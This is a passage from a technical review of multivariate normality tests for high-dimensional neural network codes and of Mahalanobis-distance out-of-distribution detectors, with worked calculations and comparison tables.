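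If the likely departures from normality are unknown, one can combine tests that are sensitive to different departures. Tenreiro (2011) combined Mardia's skewness and kurtosis tests with two BHEP tests, rejecting normality if any of the four statistics exceeds its threshold. He set each threshold higher than usual so that the combination has the intended false-alarm rate. The combination has somewhat less power against a particular departure than the single test best suited to it, but is less likely to have very low power against an unexpected one.

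### What a non-rejection is worth

Passing a normality test does not establish that the codes are normal. They may depart from normality in a direction where the test has little power, as Janssen's theorem implies, or there may be too few codes to detect the departure. For example, with 100 codes per batch from a two-dimensional $t$-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which is not normal, BHEP fails to reject normality in 74 batches out of 100.

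No real data are exactly Gaussian, so a consistent test will reject normality if the batch is large enough, even when the departure is too small to matter.

It is possible to obtain positive evidence, but the hypotheses have to change places. Ebner and Henze describe a test that starts from the assumption that the distribution is at least some distance $\Delta_0$ from normality, and tries to reject that. If $T_n$ is a statistic such as BHEP, then $T_n/n$ estimates the distance, with an approximately Gaussian error whose standard deviation one can estimate as $\hat\sigma_n/\sqrt{n}$. The test declares the codes close to Gaussian when

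$$\frac{T_n}{n} \le \Delta_0 - \frac{\hat\sigma_n}{\sqrt{n}}\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$ is the usual one-sided Gaussian threshold, 1.645 for $\alpha = 0.05$. With too little data the right-hand side becomes negative and the test cannot declare anything, which is how it should be. The hard part is choosing $\Delta_0$, because a weighted integral of squared differences between characteristic functions has no obvious practical unit. For latent codes one could set it from the distance at which a detector's false-alarm rate becomes unacceptable, though that requires simulations of its own.

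### Software

The R package MVN implements several of these tests, including Mardia's, Henze–Zirkler, Royston's, Doornik–Hansen and the energy test. *Copula Entropy* (2025) lists it in a survey of available software. The package mnt (*Affine Invariant Tests of Multivariate Normality*) accompanies Ebner and Henze's study and contains the tests they compared.

Joenssen and Vogel examined R implementations of these tests and found some so unreliable that they recommended correcting or withdrawing them. A quick check is to run an implementation on a few thousand simulated standard Gaussian batches with the same $n$ and $d$ as the real codes and count the rejections. At the 5 per cent level, the test should reject about one batch in twenty. For tests that are not affine invariant, such as Royston's, the simulated batches should also have the covariance of the real codes, because the false-alarm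 rate can depend on it.

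## How the tests behave when codes have hundreds of dimensions

Chen and Xia (2019), in *A Nonparametric Normality Test for High-dimensional Data*, ran the classical tests on simulated batches of 100 standard Gaussian vectors. For each number of dimensions, they counted how often each test rejected normality in 1,000 trials. Because the data were Gaussian, every rejection was a false alarm, and a working test would have rejected normality in about 5 per cent of trials.

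| False alarms (per cent), $n = 100$ | $d=5$ | $d=20$ | $d=50$ | $d=80$ | $d=100$ | $d=200$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mardia skewness | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 11.4 | 38.4 |
| Mardia kurtosis | 4.1 | 25.4 | 99.9 | 100 | 95.0 | 99.8 |
| Henze–Zirkler | 4.8 | 5.1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Royston | 7.3 | 8.0 | 13.7 | 12.9 | 16.8 | 24.5 |
| Doornik–Hansen | 5.3 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 14.1 | – |

A neural network's codes often have 256 or 512 coordinates, and a monitoring batch may contain only a few hundred inputs, so the relevant results are on the right side of the table.

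### Whitening with too few codes

The covariance matrix of 256-dimensional codes has 32,896 distinct entries, and whitening estimates all of them from the batch. The smallest batch for which this is possible has $n = d+1$ codes. Barring exact coincidences, the whitened codes then satisfy

$$y_j^\top y_j = d, \qquad y_j^\top y_k = -1 \quad (j \neq k),$$

whatever distribution the original codes came from. Any 257 codes in 256 dimensions turn into the same regular simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a tetrahedron). An affine-invariant statistic depends only on these inner products, so it has the same value for every batch and the test has no power at all. For smaller batches the covariance matrix has no inverse. Bing and Latremouille (2025), in *High-Dimensional Invariant Tests of Multivariate Normality Based on Radial Concentration*, point out that substituting a generalised inverse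 does not help.

Larger batches have a milder version of the same problem. For $n = 1{,}000$ Gaussian codes in 256 dimensions, the squared lengths after whitening have a variance of $2d(n-d-1)/(n+1) \approx 380$, compared with 512 for the chi-squared distribution.

The difference between the exact and large-sample expectations of Mardia's kurtosis accounts for the kurtosis row of the table. For Gaussian data, the exact expectation is $d(d+2)(n-1)/(n+1)$, slightly below the large-sample value of $d(d+2)$. With 100 codes in 20 dimensions, the shortfall is 8.7, or about 1.5 large-sample standard errors. A two-sided test with the usual threshold should reject about 26 per cent of Gaussian batches, close to the 25 per cent that Chen and Xia observed. With 100 codes in 50 dimensions, the shortfall is 3.6 standard errors, and the test rejects nearly every batch.

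The skewness statistic is also too low, but its test rejects only high values, so false alarms disappear instead. In 50 dimensions, the chi-squared approximation gives $nb_1/6$ a mean of 22,100 and a standard deviation of 210, but the actual mean with 100 codes is about 21,400.

Simulated thresholds correct the false-alarm rate of the affine-invariant tests as long as $n > d+1$, but the power these tests lose in high dimensions is harder to recover. Mardia's skewness combines $d(d+1)(d+2)/6$ averages of triple products, which is 2.8 million at $d = 256$. Suppose that, in a sample of 1,000 codes, one coordinate has an exponential distribution, with skewness 2, and the other 255 are Gaussian. The exponential coordinate adds about 670 to a test statistic whose standard deviation is roughly 2,400, so the power rises from 5 per cent to perhaps 9. A one-dimensional skewness test on that coordinate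 would detect the change almost every time.

These covariance errors do not affect fixed-Gaussian tests, for which, as Chen and Xia note, goodness-of-fit and two-sample methods already exist in high dimensions.

### The Henze–Zirkler statistic at 256 dimensions

The Henze–Zirkler test has a separate problem, which would remain even if the covariance were known exactly. The numbers below are a direct calculation from the test's formulas, not a published result. For $d = 256$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the parameter $\beta$ is

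$$\beta = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\left(\frac{513 \times 1{,}000}{4}\right)^{1/260} \approx 0.74.$$

The squared lengths of the whitened codes average 256, and two codes from a high-dimensional cloud are nearly orthogonal, so the squared distance between them is about 512. The kernel for a typical pair of distinct codes is therefore

$$e^{-\beta^2 \|y_j - y_k\|^2/2} \approx e^{-0.547 \times 512/2} \approx e^{-140} \approx 10^{-61}.$$

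Some pairs are closer than average, but even the closest of the half-million pairs in a Gaussian batch has a squared distance of around 340, which gives a kernel value below $10^{-39}$. The only substantial terms in the double sum are those that compare each code with itself. There are 1,000 of them, each equal to 1, and the formula divides their sum by 1,000. The other two parts of the statistic are also negligible, so

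$$\mathrm{HZ} = 1 + (\text{terms smaller than } 10^{-37}).$$

An ordinary computer stores about 16 significant digits and will return exactly 1.

The density version of the statistic helps explain this. The test places a Gaussian bump of width 0.96 on every code, but the codes are typically 22.6 apart. The estimated density is therefore 1,000 isolated spikes, and its integrated squared difference from a smooth Gaussian is almost entirely the integral of the squared spikes. That integral is the same for any 1,000 well-separated points, so codes at random corners of a cube, where every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$, would also give 1.

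Only severe crowding of the codes changes the result. The statistic would rise by even 0.01 only if half the codes had squared lengths below about 20 after whitening, instead of 256, or if the batch contained near-duplicates. A larger batch hardly helps, because the exponent $1/(d+4)$ makes $\beta$ almost independent of $n$, and with a million codes $\beta$ would be 0.76.

The same arithmetic probably explains the jump from 0 to 100 per cent in the table. With 100 codes in 50 dimensions, the statistic already differs from 1 by less than one part in a million, so tiny errors in the approximate threshold determine whether the test always or never rejects.

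A much smaller $\beta$ avoids the collapse. Tenreiro's recommended formula gives 0.069 at $d = 256$, which makes the kernel value for a typical pair of codes about 0.3. But Ebner and Henze report that his simulations stopped at 15 dimensions. A small $\beta$ also moves BHEP towards a combination of skewness measures, which are weak at detecting symmetric departures from normality. Anyone applying a Gaussian kernel to latent codes should at least check its values on typical pairs before trusting the result.

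### Comparing nearest neighbours

Chen and Xia's own test sets its threshold with a simulation that includes the estimation error, instead of a formula. It estimates the batch's mean and covariance, draws $n$ synthetic codes from the Gaussian with those parameters, and pools them with the $n$ real codes. The statistic is the share of synthetic codes whose nearest neighbour in the pool is also synthetic.

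To find the share expected under normality, the procedure draws another synthetic batch and treats it as real data. It estimates that batch's mean and covariance, draws a further batch from the normal distribution with those values, and computes the share again. Chen and Xia repeat this 500 times and reject normality if the original share is unusually far from the average of the 500 shares in either direction.

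High-dimensional geometry helps explain why nearest neighbours can be used to detect heavy tails. When codes are nearly orthogonal, the squared distance between two of them is roughly the sum of their squared lengths, so unusually short codes are closer to the other codes than longer ones are. If the real codes are a mixture of short and long ones, while the synthetic codes all have similar lengths, many synthetic codes will have a short real code as their nearest neighbour. This lowers the share of synthetic codes whose nearest neighbour is also synthetic.

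With 100 codes and an identity covariance, Chen and Xia's test detected a $t$-distribution with $d/2$ degrees of freedom in 53 per cent of batches at $d = 20$, 87 per cent at $d = 100$ and 92 per cent at $d = 300$. The detection rate of an older test by Smith and Jain, which also compares real and synthetic codes, stayed near its false-alarm rate of 5 per cent at every dimension. Chen and Xia also applied their test to gene-expression data from 150 lung-cancer samples, using 100 random selections of 200 genes, and every selection gave a p-value of 0.

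Their proof that the false-alarm rate approaches its nominal level requires stricter conditions than these simulations suggest. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix must stay between fixed positive bounds, and the estimate of the matrix must be accurate. Their estimator sets small covariances to zero, so its accuracy requires a sparse covariance matrix and a dimension that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$. A batch would need far more than $256^2 = 65{,}536$ codes for 256 dimensions to be small relative to $\sqrt{n}$.

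Chen and Xia report good false-alarm rates well outside this range, with $d$ up to 300 and only 100 codes, but they used covariances with many zero or tiny entries. Bing and Latremouille tried a dense random covariance matrix and found false-alarm rates of 42 per cent at $d = 100$ and 59 per cent at $d = 300$. There is no particular reason to expect latent codes to have a sparse covariance, so these high rates are a serious objection to using the test on them.

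### Measuring the spread of lengths without whitening

Bing and Latremouille avoid estimating the full covariance matrix. Their test measures the distance of each code from the batch mean,

$$R_i = \|z_i - \bar z\|,$$

and compares the spread of these distances with the spread expected for a Gaussian of the same covariance. For large $d$ the distances are approximately Gaussian, with standard deviation

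$$\frac{\sqrt{\Delta}}{2}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For $\Sigma = I$ this gives $\Delta = 2$ and a standard deviation of 0.71, the thickness of the thin shell on which Gaussian codes lie. Two traces are much easier to estimate than 32,896 covariances, and the method never inverts a matrix.

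The main statistic divides the range of the distances, $R_{\max} - R_{\min}$, by their estimated standard deviation. Under normality, it should behave like the range of $n$ independent standard Gaussian numbers, which is quick to simulate. For 1,000 numbers the average range is about 6.5, so the distances of 1,000 codes from $N(0, I)$ should span about 4.6. The test rejects ranges that are too large or too small. Bing and Latremouille recommend combining it with a similar test on the interquartile range, and use this combination in their main simulations.

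The test should reject when the codes' distances from the mean vary either too much or too little for a Gaussian with the same covariance. Heavy tails and mixtures of different scales make the distances vary too much. Two equal clusters make them vary too little, because the separation between the clusters adds nearly the same amount to every code's distance but greatly increases $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$, and with it the variation expected under a Gaussian.

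Bing and Latremouille prove that the power of the range test tends to 1 for several classes of alternatives:

- clusters with different means, if the separation is large enough relative to the spread within clusters;
- mixtures whose components have different total variances;
- heavy-tailed elliptical distributions, such as the multivariate $t$;
- distributions built from independent coordinates with excess kurtosis.

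For clusters with identity covariance that differ by the same amount in every coordinate, that amount only has to be large compared with $d^{-1/4}$. The required difference per coordinate shrinks as the dimension $d$ grows, because many small differences add up in the distances.

The table compares the combined test with Chen and Xia's for batches of 100 codes. The figures for Chen and Xia's test come from Bing and Latremouille's comparison and differ slightly from those in the 2019 version. In the scale mixture, half the codes have variance $1 + 1.8/\sqrt d$ and half $1 - 1.8/\sqrt d$. Both power comparisons set $\Sigma$ to the identity matrix.

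| Rate of rejection (per cent) | Test | $d=20$ | $d=100$ | $d=300$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, identity covariance | Bing and Latremouille | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| | Chen and Xia | 4.3 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Gaussian, dense random covariance | Bing and Latremouille | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| | Chen and Xia | 7.2 | 41.7 | 58.6 |
| $t$, $d/2$ degrees of freedom | Bing and Latremouille | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Chen and Xia | 58.5 | 91.3 | 93.0 |
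| Scale mixture | Bing and Latremouille | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Chen and Xia | 45.8 | 81.7 | 81.6 |

A batch in which a few inputs have shifted is closer to an unbalanced mixture. In one of Bing and Latremouille's simulations, 95 per cent of the codes came from $N(0, I)$ and 5 per cent from the same Gaussian with 1 added to every coordinate. With 100 codes, the combined test detected the mixture in 22 per cent of batches at $d = 20$ and 96 per cent at $d = 100$. Nearly all the power came from the range, because five unusual codes barely affect the quartiles.

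Changes confined to a few coordinates are much harder to detect. With 100 codes in 100 dimensions, Bing and Latremouille drew some coordinates from a $t$-distribution with 25 degrees of freedom and left the rest Gaussian. The combined test rejected 96 per cent of batches when half the coordinates were affected, but only 7 per cent when a tenth were. Like other radial tests, it can miss departures from normality in the directions of the codes.

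The theory needs many directions to contribute to the lengths. Its main condition concerns an effective rank,

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{\lambda_1^2},$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. This equals $d$ for an identity covariance and is close to 1 when a single direction dominates. The proof of the false-alarm rate requires $\rho$ to grow faster than $\log^5(nd)$. For 1,000 codes in 256 dimensions, $\log^5(nd)$ is about 300,000, while $\rho$ cannot exceed 256, so the theorem gives little assurance at realistic sizes.

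The simulations are more encouraging. When each eigenvalue is 7 per cent smaller than the one before, the effective rank is only about 7, yet false-alarm rates stayed between 4.9 and 5.6 per cent for $d$ from 2,000 to 10,000. This matters for latent codes because their variance often lies in relatively few directions. Still, it would be sensible to simulate the test with the actual codes' covariance before using it.

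The test is invariant to rotations, translations and uniform scaling, but not to rescaling a single coordinate. Network units with much larger variances than the others will therefore dominate the distances. Whitening every batch with the same covariance, estimated beforehand from a large reference sample, would reduce this problem without fitting the transformation to each batch.

The distances can also help find the cause of a rejection. In data on the expression of 1,953 genes in 258 patients, Bing and Latremouille's test rejected normality, and a plot of the sorted distances showed 11 patients well separated from the rest. Without those 11, the test no longer rejected normality.

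### Testing one slice at a time

Another way to avoid a large covariance matrix is to project the codes onto a single direction $u$ of unit length and test the resulting numbers $u^\top z_i$, called a slice. The Cramér–Wold theorem provides the justification: the distributions of all the slices together determine the distribution of the vector. The proof takes one line with characteristic functions, since

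$$\varphi_z(su) = E\left[e^{is\,u^\top z}\right] = \varphi_{u^\top z}(s),$$

and every vector of frequencies is some number $s$ times some unit vector $u$. In particular, codes follow $N(0, I)$ exactly when every slice follows $N(0, 1)$.

The theorem requires all the one-dimensional projections, but a practical test uses a finite number. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1984 that this is a severe limitation in high dimensions. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) explains their result that most one-dimensional projections look close to Gaussian, whatever the structure of the data, if the data vectors have nearly equal lengths and are nearly orthogonal. The corners of a high-dimensional cube, for example, satisfy these conditions. *Approximation of projections of random vectors* (2009) extends the result to projections onto several dimensions at once.

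The earlier example of codes on the coordinate axes shows how this happens. Let $d = 256$ and let every code lie on a randomly chosen axis at a distance of about $\sqrt{d} = 16$ from the origin. In a slice along a random direction $u$, each code's value is its distance from the origin times one of the coordinates of $u$, with a random sign. Those coordinates behave like Gaussian numbers with standard deviation $1/16$, so the slice looks like a sample from $N(0,1)$. If the codes' lengths are distributed like those of Gaussian vectors, the kurtosis is 258 along one of the axes, but along a random direction it is 3 on average, the Gaussian value, and typically differs from 3 by about 0.3. With 100 codes the standard error of the sample kurtosis is about 0.5, so a test on one random slice would detect this distribution only about 10 per cent of the time.

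A departure in one coordinate can be even harder to find. In the earlier example, one exponential coordinate with skewness 2 is among 255 Gaussian ones. A random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/16$ with that coordinate's axis, and skewness shrinks with the cube of the cosine, so the slice has a skewness of about $2/16^3 \approx 0.0005$. Bringing the standard error down to that size would take about 25 million codes. Drawing more directions helps little, because fewer than one in $10^{15}$ random directions lies within 60 degrees of the axis. SIGReg also relies on random slices, so it has the same problem.

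Slices are better at detecting wide variation in length. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011) shows that most slices look like a mixture of Gaussians with different scales when the lengths vary substantially, and this mixture has heavier tails than a single Gaussian. It also proves that the conditions Diaconis and Freedman gave for such limits are essentially necessary as well as sufficient. For a spherical $t$-distribution, every slice is equally heavy-tailed, so the choice of direction doesn't matter. Even then, a slice discards most of the evidence. In the simulation with $d = 100$ and 50 degrees of freedom, each slice has an excess kurtosis of only 0.13, far below the standard error of 0.5 for 100 codes, while the test on lengths detected virtually every batch.

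One could search for the most revealing direction instead of drawing it at random, as Fattorini did in 1986 by looking for the projection that appeared least normal. In high dimensions, such a search will find apparent non-normality even in perfectly Gaussian data. If there are no more codes than dimensions and the codes are linearly independent, any chosen pattern of values, such as two tight clusters, can be produced up to scale by projecting the codes onto some direction. A search therefore needs either a threshold set by repeating the whole search on simulated Gaussian batches, or a second batch on which to test the direction found in the first.

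## Mahalanobis distance on the features of a classifier

The codes of an image classifier usually form one cluster per class, so a single Gaussian fits them poorly. In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues instead fitted a Gaussian to each class and scored a new input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The method needs no retraining, works on one input at a time, and has become a standard baseline for OOD detection.

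### The detector

Suppose the $N$ training images have codes $z_i$ and class labels $y_i$. The detector computes the mean $\hat\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and one covariance matrix that all classes share,

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\,\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\hat\mu_c)(z_i-\hat\mu_c)^\top.$$

The score of a new code $z$ is its squared distance to the nearest class mean,

$$M(z) = \min_c\,(z-\hat\mu_c)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\hat\mu_c),$$

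and a high score suggests an OOD input. Users normally set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar images pass. The share of OOD images that also pass is the detector's miss rate. Most papers call it FPR95, because they count familiar images as the positive class.

Lee's version used a logistic regression to combine the scores of several layers. According to *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), the field has since moved to using only the last hidden layer, from which the classifier computes its logits, the raw class scores it converts to probabilities.

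The classes share a covariance because there are rarely enough images to estimate a separate one for each class. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has over a million training images but only about 1,300 per class, not many more than the 1,024 coordinates a code may have.

The form of a classifier's last layer gives some reason to hope that the classes are Gaussian with equal covariances, but does not imply it. If they were, Bayes' rule would give class probabilities that depend on the code only through linear functions, because the quadratic term $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ is the same for every class and cancels. The last layer computes probabilities of this form. However, a classifier learns the probability of each class given the code, and many different distributions of codes are compatible with the same class probabilities, while OOD detection depends on the distribution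 of the codes.

If the assumption held and the means and covariance were exact, the squared distance of a familiar code to its own class mean would follow a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. For $d = 1{,}024$, this distribution has a mean of 1,024, a standard deviation of 45 and an upper 5 per cent point of about 1,100. One could then turn each score into a p-value, the probability that a familiar image would score at least as high.

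### Tests of the Gaussian assumption

*IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) ran the Shapiro–Wilk test on the codes from four layers of a DenseNet, a convolutional image classifier. The test was run separately for each coordinate and class of the training data, and the values of $W$ were averaged within each layer. The average was close to 1 in the three earlier layers but lower in the last hidden layer, which most versions of the detector now use. Each coordinate is an average over positions in the image, and averages of many values tend to look Gaussian. Early layers have more positions to average, which probably explains the difference.

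With a large sample, the test can clearly reject normality even when $W$ is close to 1. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, tested the logits of a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network is Bayesian, meaning that it has a probability distribution over its weights, so each draw of weights gives different logits for the same image. For each digit, they pooled the correct class's logit from 500 draws for each of 1,000 images, then tested 5,000 values chosen at random from the pool. $W$ was between 0.983 and 0.998, yet the test rejected normality for all ten digits, with p-values below 0.00005.

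They also applied the Henze–Zirkler test to the full ten-logit vectors, with 3,000 draws per image. The statistic ranged from 1.06 to 2.10. For Gaussian data of this size and dimension, Henze and Zirkler's formulas give a mean of about 0.995 and a standard deviation of about 0.005, so even the smallest value was about twelve standard deviations above the mean. The test also rejected normality when they pooled the images of each class.

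These results are only indirect evidence about Lee's assumption. The tests on single images examine how the logits vary as the weights change, whereas the detector has fixed weights and assumes a Gaussian distribution across different images of a class. The pooled tests mix both kinds of variation.

Müller and Hein tested the Gaussian assumption more directly. They fitted the detector to the 1,024-dimensional codes of SwinV2-B, an ImageNet classifier, then drew synthetic codes from the fitted Gaussians and compared their lengths with those of the real codes. Within a class, the real lengths varied widely, with heavy tails, while the synthetic lengths hardly varied. The average length of the real codes also differed a lot between classes. Plots of the centred codes against Gaussian quantiles showed heavy tails as well.

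The classes did not share a covariance either. Müller and Hein measured the squared relative difference between a class's variance and the shared variance, averaged over all directions and classes. It was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, so in a typical direction the shared variance was wrong by about half. It was only 0.05 for a vision transformer (ViT) trained with the augreg recipe, whose codes looked nearly Gaussian on the quantile plot. Even 0.05 is too large to be chance, because sampling error with more than 1,000 images per class would contribute at most 0.002.

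### Good rankings with bad p-values

A detector can separate familiar from OOD images very well even if its Gaussian model is wrong. Its AUROC will be high if OOD codes are usually further from the class means than familiar ones. Raina and Schmah's digit classifier shows that the shape of the distribution may matter little. They rejected normality almost everywhere, but with 5,000 training images, averaging each image's logits over the draws and taking the largest average gave AUROCs between 0.93 and 1.00 on four OOD datasets.

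P-values from the chi-squared table are much more fragile. Suppose that codes have 1,024 coordinates and that heavy tails give the squared distances of familiar images a standard deviation of 300, instead of the chi-squared value of 45, around the same mean of 1,024. Suppose also that OOD images average 2,000 with a standard deviation of 300, and that both distributions are roughly bell-shaped. The AUROC is then about 0.99. A threshold of about 1,520, set on held-out familiar images, flags 5 per cent of familiar images and about 95 per cent of OOD images. The chi-squared threshold for the same 5 per cent false-alarm rate is about 1,100, which would flag 40 per cent of familiar images. About one familiar image in ten would get a p-value below $10^{-13}$.

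Ranks give a safer p-value. If $k$ of $m$ held-out familiar images score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is $(k+1)/(m+1)$. This is valid for any distribution of scores, provided that new familiar images come from the same distribution as the held-out ones and that neither set was used to fit the detector. With 1,000 held-out images, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, which reflects the amount of data better than the $10^{-13}$ from the table.

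### Too few images for the covariance

The chi-squared p-values can be wrong even for Gaussian codes, because of errors in estimating a large covariance matrix. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) drew training and test codes from the same Gaussian, fitted a model to the training codes, and measured the distances of both sets to it. The test codes were further from the model than the training codes, and the gap grew with the dimension.

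The size of the gap follows from standard results on Gaussian samples. With $n$ training codes, the squared distance averages exactly $d$ on the training codes, but on new codes from the same Gaussian its expectation is

$$\frac{d\,(n+1)}{n-d-2}.$$

For $d = 2{,}000$ and $n = 5{,}000$ this is about 3,340. The 5 per cent point of the chi-squared distribution is about 2,105, so almost every new familiar code would trigger a false alarm. Sharing one covariance across classes helps because it can be estimated from all the training images, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 of them. Even so, a similar calculation for 2,048-dimensional Gaussian codes gives a false-alarm rate of about 40 per cent instead of the intended 5.

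Thresholds from held-out images would correct the false alarms, but estimation error also worsens the ranking. In the simulation with $d = 2{,}000$, Maciejewski and colleagues found that OOD codes were recognisable only at distances above about 62, compared with about 45 for a typical training code. With 20,000 training codes, this limit fell to 50.

In another simulation, with two classes of 1,000 codes each in 2,000 dimensions, the detector's AUROC was about 0.5. This is unsurprising because a shared covariance fitted to 2,000 codes in two classes has rank at most 1,998, so it has no inverse. The local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density of codes around a new code with the density around its neighbours, kept an AUROC above 0.8. But the simulated codes had identity covariance, which favours methods that use ordinary distances.

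The evidence from real classifiers is mixed. Maciejewski and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes. They compared LOF with distances that use no covariance (Euclidean), only the variances of the coordinates (diagonal), one full covariance for all classes (shared), or one full covariance per class. The table gives the AUROCs. SVHN is a dataset of photographs of house numbers.

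| Trained on | OOD images | Euclidean | Diagonal | Shared | Per class | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.782 | 0.859 | 0.872 |
| | SVHN | 0.930 | 0.866 | 0.911 | 0.893 | 0.930 |
| | Random noise | 0.988 | 0.946 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.733 | 0.698 | 0.657 | 0.694 | 0.734 |
| | SVHN | 0.752 | 0.859 | 0.818 | 0.813 | 0.835 |
| | Random noise | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.959 |

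The shared covariance is the usual remedy for classes with few examples. Here it detected noise perfectly but gave the worst results on the OOD images closest to the training data. Each training set had only one network, so the exact ranking of the methods is uncertain.

A related problem is that codes may hardly vary in some directions. For the last hidden layer of a DenseNet, Gomes and colleagues found that the covariance had a condition number (the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue) of $3.5 \times 10^{21}$. Ordinary computer arithmetic is not precise enough to invert such a matrix reliably, so implementations often use a pseudo-inverse, which gives zero weight to directions with no variance. But an OOD code may stand out because it deviates in a direction in which the training codes don't vary, and the pseudo-inverse discards that evidence.

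Gomes and colleagues instead kept only the variances of the coordinates and replaced the standardised distance with the Fisher–Rao distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. When a coordinate differs from the class mean by $\delta$ and has standard deviation $\sigma$, their formula simplifies to

$$2\sqrt2\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right).$$

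This is close to $\delta/\sigma$ for small deviations but grows only logarithmically for large ones, so a single extreme coordinate has less effect. With settings tuned on artificially perturbed training images, the average miss rate over six networks was 20.5 per cent, against 23.0 for Lee's detector. Results improved for three networks and got worse for the other three. The new method also included a score from the logits, so the change of distance may not account for all of the average improvement.

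### Codes of different lengths

For SwinV2-B, Müller and Hein found that the Mahalanobis score rose with the length of the code, for familiar and OOD images alike. Writing a code as $z = ru$, with length $r$ and direction $u$, helps to explain this. Its squared distance to a class mean is

$$r^2\,u^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}u \;-\; 2r\,u^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu_c \;+\; \hat\mu_c^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu_c.$$

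If the code points in an unfamiliar direction, the first term grows with the square of the code's length. A short OOD code can therefore be closer to a class mean than many familiar codes are. Black or single-colour images often produce short codes because they activate the network weakly, so the detector can miss images that look nothing like its training data.

Mahalanobis++ divides every code by its length, $z/\|z\|$, before computing the class means, the covariance and the distances. Müller and Hein tested it on 44 ImageNet classifiers with five OOD datasets. The average miss rate fell from 42.5 to 34.9 per cent, with improvements for 41 of the 44 classifiers. They also tested 17 kinds of synthetic image, counting a miss rate of 10 per cent or more as a failure. For SwinV2-B, the original distance failed on 10 of the 17 kinds, while the normalised distance did not fail on any. On eight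 classifiers for CIFAR-100, normalisation lowered the average miss rate from 52.5 to 44.1 per cent.

The remedy did not help when the lengths were already well behaved. Two of the three classifiers that got worse were ViTs trained with augreg, whose miss rates rose from 25.7 to 28.3 per cent and from 21.0 to 23.9 per cent.

Müller and Hein attribute the gains from normalisation to a better Gaussian fit. Normalisation straightened the quantile plots for SwinV2-B and reduced the mismatch between class variances and the shared variance from 0.26 to 0.12. But removing the influence of length could improve the ranking even without making the codes more Gaussian. Detection improved when they artificially lengthened OOD codes and worsened when they shortened them, which supports this simpler explanation. Normalisation does not make the chi-squared p-values trustworthy either, because a mismatch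 of 0.12 is still more than twice that of the augreg ViT.

### Directions that all classes share

Much of the variation in a code may have nothing to do with class, and it adds noise to the distance. In 2021, Jie Ren and colleagues proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training codes together:

$$M_{\mathrm{rel}}(z) = M(z) - (z-\hat\mu_0)^\top\hat\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\hat\mu_0).$$

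Here $\hat\mu_0$ and $\hat\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of all training codes, regardless of class. Up to constants, the score compares a code's log density under the nearest class with its log density under the background Gaussian, which has mean $\hat\mu_0$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma_0$.

The overall covariance $\hat\Sigma_0$ is the shared covariance $\hat\Sigma$ plus the covariance of the class means. After whitening by $\hat\Sigma$, the two covariances differ only in the directions that separate the class means, and $C$ classes have at most $C-1$ such directions. Every other direction contributes equally to both distances, so it cancels when the relative score subtracts one from the other. For a classifier with 10 classes and 2,048-dimensional codes, the score therefore depends on at most 9 directions. This removes much of the noise, but also any evidence in the other directions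 that an image is OOD.

With 1,000 classes and 1,024 coordinates, few directions cancel exactly, but those that barely separate the classes nearly cancel. The relative distance should therefore help most with OOD images close to the training data, because these may differ from it mainly in the directions that distinguish classes. Müller and Hein's results are consistent with this. The relative distance's average miss rate was about 4.6 percentage points lower than the original's on NINCO, a set of images checked by hand to exclude ImageNet objects, but only 0.7 points lower across all five OOD datasets.

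The table gives their miss rates in per cent for SwinV2-B and for ConvNeXtV2-B, a convolutional network. SSB-hard and NINCO are the OOD datasets closest to ImageNet.

| Classifier | Distance | SSB-hard | NINCO | Textures | OpenImages-O | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | Original | 81.4 | 58.2 | 41.5 | 23.2 | 3.5 |
| | Normalised | 62.0 | 31.3 | 28.7 | 9.7 | 1.6 |
| | Relative | 74.0 | 48.2 | 39.7 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
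| | Relative, normalised | 62.5 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 3.9 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | Original | 53.8 | 30.3 | 30.4 | 9.4 | 1.4 |
| | Normalised | 46.9 | 22.4 | 26.5 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| | Relative | 54.6 | 28.1 | 33.2 | 11.7 | 2.0 |
| | Relative, normalised | 51.6 | 24.7 | 32.1 | 11.3 | 2.2 |

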